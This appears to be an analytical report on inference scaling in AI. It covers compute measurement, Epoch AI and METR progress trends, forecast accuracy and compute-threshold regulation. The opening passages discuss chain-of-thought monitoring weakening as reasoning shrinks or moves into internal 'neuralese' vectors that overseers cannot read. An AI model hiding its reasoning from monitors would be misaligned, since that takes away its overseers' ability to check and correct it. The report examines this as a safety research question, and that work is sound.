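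Five months later, the evidence looked better than they had feared. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally more informative and that reinforcement learning had not made them materially less so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced the study in December 2025, still mentioned the worry that changes in training, data or scale could undo this. By September 2026, that worry had proved justified. The finding about length has held up, since Astra too is easier to follow when it writes more, but it now writes less. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated in May.

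The most specific forecast came from *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional leading company lets its models reason in internal vectors, called neuralese, starting in March 2027. The model feeds vectors from its last layers back into its first layers as it moves on to later tokens. A vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more information than one word, and such a model could reason for a long time without writing any of it down.

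Recurrent depth is a much smaller step, because the loop ends when the model writes its next token and a long argument still has to pass through text. An August 2026 study that Raschka describes came closer to the scenario. Its one-billion-parameter model combined each new token with the final internal state from the previous token. The model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions.

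*AI 2027* was therefore right that reasoning would start to move out of text, though it predicted this a little later than it happened. The mechanism it proposed has not appeared in any model that a leading company has described. OpenAI's clearest evidence is for a more ordinary cause, which is that a better base model needs to write less. Korbak and colleagues' vaguer prediction, which gave no date and no single cause, has held up well.

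### Measuring computation when tokens no longer do

Until 2025, a researcher could compare the inference compute of two models of similar size by counting the tokens they wrote. Loops and teams break that comparison. The table shows three imaginary systems, each built on a model with 100 layers and 100 billion active parameters. It ignores attention and whatever the agents read:

| System | Tokens written | Operations | Longest chain of steps |
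|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one long attempt | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| The same model with every layer run twice | 500,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| 100 agents working separately, 10,000 tokens each | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 million |

All three systems do the same amount of work, but the looped model uses half as many tokens as the others, so counting tokens understates its work. Token counts also don't distinguish the first system from the third, even though the agents could never solve a problem that needs ten million steps in sequence.

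Counting operations corrects the first error. The usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token assumes that each layer runs once, so it rises to about four when every layer runs twice. The count also has to include the tokens that agents read. OpenAI's figure of 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes covers only output. If each of the 2.7 million messages had 500 tokens and reached 100 agents, reading them would have added another 135 billion tokens. Outsiders usually can't calculate the total because companies don't publish the size of their models or how many times the layers run.

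*Metrics of model ability* (2026) considers what to report when a model's score keeps rising with spending. A score at one fixed budget is then misleading, especially since new models seem to improve most at high budgets, where they reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. The paper suggests reporting the return on further spending. If gains are log-linear, this is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending. If performance follows a power law, it is the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of the spending. For example, if ten times the spending doubles the score, the elasticity is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3.

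Price is also a flawed measure of how much reasoning a system does. The estimated cost of o3's ARC-AGI run rose tenfold in four months, although its token count stayed the same. Redwood Research's measure, the cost of a task as a share of what a person would charge, has the same weakness, but it works equally well for one long chain of thought, a looped model or 10,000 agents.

Elapsed time gives some indication of how the computation was arranged, which operation counts and cost do not, because steps that depend on each other can't run at once. A result that took 10,000 agents 88 hours is different from one that took a single agent a century, even at the same total cost. Testers can also repeat the AI Security Institute's measurement without written reasoning on each new model, to see how much of the work has moved out of the text. The last missing number is the amount of compute per task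 in training, which only the developers can supply. Without it, outsiders can see that a curve is still rising, but they can't tell how far the model has gone beyond its training.

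## How forecasts of AI progress fared, and how to forecast with two kinds of scaling

Inference scaling could have made up for a slowdown in ordinary training, so that the long-run trends in overall AI progress continued, or it could have added to the gains from ordinary training and made progress faster. The two broadest public measures both show faster progress since 2024.

### The break in Epoch AI's index

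The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that did not use long reasoning, and another to the scores of record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second also starts higher, at 137.3 on the day OpenAI announced o1, compared with 132.6 for the first line on that day. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, and then progress more than twice as fast. If the older line had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146, which o3 passed in April 2025.

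The size of the jump fits Epoch AI's estimate of a compute-equivalent gain of about ten for the first reasoning models. Total training compute grows about fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Together these are equivalent to compute growing 24-fold a year, so a tenfold gain takes about nine months. The close match is partly luck, because both rates are rough and the sixfold figure may already include some of the gain from reasoning.

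Epoch AI extended the reasoning line past its data, with a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives the two records that followed:

| Model and release date | Projected score | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |

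Both models scored above the line, and the second was at the very top of the range, about five months ahead of schedule. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, so it hardly matters whether the second model was just inside or just outside the range. These re-estimates have moved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 154.0 to 153.1.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data from December 2021 onward, found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. Only a few models set a record in any one year, so a single release can shift the estimated date by months.

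Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the test. On the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well.

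The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up may be much smaller in other kinds of work.

### METR's time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR has it attempt a large set of software tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against the time each task takes a person, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the series starts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and the last column extends each trend from there:

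| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 45 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 124 hours |

Anyone who extrapolates from this series has to choose a starting year, and the choice changes the forecast almost sixfold within 13 months. The measured trend also depends on the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's previous set of 170 tasks and 89 days on its newer set of 228.

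There is good reason to distrust the fastest figure, because part of the apparent speed-up on this measure probably comes from the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range just as reasoning models arrived. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour.

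Other sources of error affect the estimated time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

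METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and it had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

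### Why progress sped up

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change in 2024, but developers made several changes within a few months. They began using more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to write long chains of thought. Epoch AI says its data can't separate their effects. The flat result on WeirdML V2 is weak evidence that reinforcement learning mattered most, since progress sped up on the kinds of task that developers trained on, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

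A newer explanation is that AI now helps to build AI. This can't explain much of the change in 2024, when models were far less capable, but it may explain a second speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. Outsiders can't check the judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

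Public data are at least consistent with a second speed-up. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points in the 13 months from o1's announcement to October 2025, and by about 24 points in the next 13 months. This comparison depends heavily on the dates chosen, since the record was below the trend in October 2025 and well above it in November 2026.

A small experiment shows that better models can save researchers time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, so it doesn't establish that research as a whole sped up by that much.

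These explanations fit the past about equally well but imply different futures. A speed-up from expanding reinforcement learning ends when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, but one from AI's help with research could continue or grow, because each better model helps to build the next.

### Forecasts scored against events

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups also gave only 9.3% and 21.4% chances to the accuracy that models achieved on the MATH benchmark by mid-2025. Inference scaling explains the error about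 the Olympiad better than the error about MATH. Lightman and colleagues had already got 78% of a sample of MATH problems right in 2023, so the forecasters had underestimated progress before reasoning models existed.

Forecasters hardly reacted to the new models. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from early 2025, reports that after o3 the date for strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved about a year closer on the forecasting site Metaculus, to mid-2031, and from 2030 to 2029 on the prediction market Manifold. Both dates had been drifting by similar amounts before o3. The post suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for gains from chain of thought.

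Nobody can yet tell whether those dates are right, but a one-year shift is about what a one-off jump worth nine months would justify. If forecasters had expected the pace of progress to more than double, they would have cut a seven-year wait to about three years, assuming that AGI corresponds to some fixed score on an index like Epoch AI's. They treated reasoning models as a single step forward, but the index has since kept rising at the faster rate.

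In May 2025 Epoch AI considered how long the compute used for reinforcement learning could keep growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3. It started from an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs used a little over 10²⁶ in total, about 170 times as many. Closing that gap would take slightly more than two tenfold increases, or seven to eleven months at one increase every three to five months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress might slow.

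The first part came true within two months, at least for one company. GovAI reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI's starting figure may have been too high, since it assumed that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% of pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues put the share for R1-Zero at 3.75%. But when reinforcement learning compute grows this fast, a fivefold error in the starting figure moves the predicted date by only two to four months.

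The possible slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, similarly predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a large share of compute. There is still a year left for that to happen. Epoch AI had allowed that better data and algorithms might sustain progress after growth in compute slowed, and AI's help with research may now be sustaining progress too.

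In the February 2025 Epoch AI essay where he gave the 3-in-5 chance of superhuman theorem proving by the end of 2027, Matthew Barnett also predicted that AI would do best where training text covers the subject well and a computer can easily check the answer. Jobs such as video editing meet neither condition, because nobody has written down what makes an edit good and a person has to judge each attempt. Barnett therefore expected AI to excel at mathematics long before agents could reliably operate ordinary office software, and he did not expect reasoning models to automate AI research from end to end within a few years.

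The mathematics forecast looks good a year before its deadline. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, though nobody has run Barnett's test, in which an AI has 30 days to settle any statement it is given. Barnett's other predictions were right in their reasoning but less accurate in their categories. Agents that work by typing commands improved quickly, and the best now solve most TerminalBench tasks. But those tasks meet Barnett's criterion because a computer can check them, even though they count as computer use. METR found that models couldn't design a useful evaluation, which fits the prediction about research.

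Barnett also expected developers to train models to work in teams as another way to use more inference compute, because people scale up their thinking by adding staff. The essay gave no date or size, but it was right about the method, which the Navier–Stokes run used with about 10,000 agents.

Forecasts of the time horizon missed in both directions within half a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that a huge expansion of reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate. Cotra (2026) described the opposite error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra had started from the historical rate, which implied somewhat under 20 hours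 by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

The 12-hour figure has a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR doesn't trust readings above 16 hours on those tasks, so the measure Cotra used can no longer show whether 24 hours was right.

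### Forecasting with two kinds of scaling

Before 2024, a forecaster could predict much of AI progress by predicting training compute and how fast methods would improve. Forecasters now also need to account for inference compute, which users can change from one question to the next and which stops growing when answers cost too much. Doing so takes four extra pieces of work.

A forecast first has to separate one-time gains from gains that can recur. Teaching models to reason at length was a one-time change, and so was raising reinforcement learning from about 1% of training compute to parity with pretraining. While it was catching up, reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold every three to five months, or between 250 and 10,000 times a year. Afterwards it grows about fourfold a year, along with the rest of training compute, so extending the earlier rate would greatly overestimate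 its growth.

Recurring gains come from larger training runs, better methods and cheaper chips, and for a while from longer thinking. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb for adding the two kinds of compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective growth = growth in pretraining + 0.7 × growth in inference

The 0.7 comes from studies in which increasing inference tenfold helped as much as increasing training compute by a factor of three to ten. Ruiloba Portilla later measured a similar trade-off on GPQA. Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, and inference per task grows tenfold, or one order of magnitude. The effective growth is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 orders of magnitude, the same as a 20-fold increase in training compute. If inference stopped growing, effective growth would fall to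 0.6, and a forecaster who expected 1.3 to continue would overestimate progress by more than a factor of two. The rule also needs adjusting for each kind of task, since extra tokens help far more on FrontierMath than on medical conversations.

How long inference can keep growing depends on what the alternative costs, which is usually a person's time. Suppose an AI does a task for $1 and a person charges $1,000. There is room for three tenfold increases before the AI costs as much as the person:

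$1 → $10 → $100 → $1,000

If computation per task grows tenfold each year and its price stays the same, the cost of a task reaches the acceptable limit after three years. If each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points to the success rate, longer thinking adds 30 points by then, and any further gain would cost too much.

Falling prices make the room last longer. If the price of computation falls by a factor of four each year, a tenfold increase in use raises the cost of a task by only 2.5 times:

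| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in cost per task | Time until the AI costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 3 years |
| Twofold | 5 times | 4.3 years |
| Fourfold | 2.5 times | 7.5 years |
| Tenfold | None | Never |

Progress continues after the cost reaches $1,000, because use can still grow as fast as prices fall. If prices fall fourfold each year, use can grow fourfold, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Longer thinking then adds six points a year, down from ten.

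The calculation in the table requires the price per token or per operation. Most published figures, including the "~10x/year" in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, are closer to the rate at which the cost of getting the same result falls. That cost falls partly because newer models need fewer tokens, so a forecaster who has already predicted the number of tokens would count this saving twice by using these figures. Prices per token fall less reliably, and GPT-5.2's tokens cost more than o4-mini's.

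The limit of $1,000 isn't fixed either. Greenblatt's distinction between larger tasks and costlier ones implies that it rises if models take on longer tasks, for which people also charge more. It doesn't apply to problems that no person can solve. A developer may also pay more than a person would charge to get an answer once, then use the reasoning to train a cheaper model. A commenter on the same early-2025 post argued that this was much of the purpose of o1, whose correct solutions could become training data for its successor. But an AI that costs nearly as much as a person won't replace many people. Ord expects there may be a period when AI can do a job as well as a person but costs more, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study it before companies use it widely.

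Finally, a forecast needs a budget as well as a score. The forecast "An AI will reach 85% on ARC-AGI by the end of 2024" came true at about $4,560 per puzzle, by ARC Prize's latest estimate, but not at $27. A usable version would be "By the end of 2027, a public model will solve 80% of these tasks at the first attempt, without feedback, for under $10 each." It specifies the number of attempts and whether the model gets feedback because each can change a score by ten points or more.

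### Extrapolating without knowing the mechanism

All this takes a lot of guesswork, and some forecasters prefer to extend the overall trend without asking what drives it. The trend already includes the combined effect of chips, money and ideas, many of which outsiders can't observe. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models up to June 2026, gave a reasonable range for the next two records without estimating the compute used for them. Building the same prediction from training runs and inference budgets would have required guessing nearly every number.

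*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues to policymakers that the slope deserves more attention than the level, because if horizons keep doubling every few months, it matters little whether the best model stands at 12 or 16 hours today. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since errors in the human times hardly affected the slope. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark and disputes it.

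A rough test is to apply such a forecast to the period when reasoning models arrived. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Doubling that every 196.5 days gives just under two hours by late November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly three and would have predicted that level about ten months late. That is not bad for a method that takes no account of reinforcement learning or chains of thought, although the test favors the forecast, because METR calculated the doubling time partly from the later models. On Epoch AI's index, the same approach did badly. Extending the line for ordinary models from 2024 gives 146 for November 2026, when the record was 174.

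Extrapolating the trend therefore worked well between breaks but did not predict the break itself. Only a forecaster with a reason to expect a new method could have allowed for a break, and in early 2024 that forecaster would have had to guess both when the method would arrive and how much steeper it would make the trend.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection to any of these lines in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good vertical axis. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a unit of capability with that property. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so whether progress is steady or speeding up may depend on the scale. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is an example, because the doublings on METR's chart all look equal but some were much easier than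 others.

Lewis's objection is stronger against claims about the general pace of progress than against forecasts of particular results. Epoch AI's range for the next record could have been wrong whether or not each point on the index is worth the same. But policymakers seldom need to know the next index score. The useful predictions are about what models will be able to do and at what price, and making them requires working out how the trend line relates to actual tasks.

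### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶ together with a company's revenue. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds but might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer, since 0.7 × 4 is 2.8 orders of magnitude.

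In February 2025 Ord wrote for Forethought that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating models by training compute thresholds. In the milder version he published with GovAI in October, he writes that training compute has become a less precise guide to what a model can do, but that this does not necessarily mean regulators should abandon the thresholds.

Measured trade-offs between training and inference support the milder version. Extra inference usually stops helping after a few orders of magnitude, and sometimes sooner. If it stopped helping at a hundredfold, the model in Ord's example would perform like one trained with 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one. Larger models can also think for longer, so the most capable systems will probably still be those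 trained with a lot of compute. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts towards the training total, so reasoning models are more likely to cross a threshold than their base models.

Barnett used similar evidence against another of Ord's suggestions, that developers might move most of their compute from training to serving users. Studies of earlier ways to trade one for the other suggest that developers do best when they use roughly similar amounts of compute for each. If that also holds for reasoning models, training compute will remain a fair guide to the scale of a developer's effort. However, Barnett had very little data on reasoning models.

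Regulators could adjust the thresholds in several ways. Adding inference compute to the total is the least practical, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how somebody used it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less obvious.

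Another option is to regulate models by what they can do in tests. The AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, while California's law does not allow this. The Act's code of practice also requires developers to account for inference compute. Capability tests need to give models plenty of inference compute, because gains as large as those the AI Security Institute found on FrontierMath could move a model across a capability threshold.
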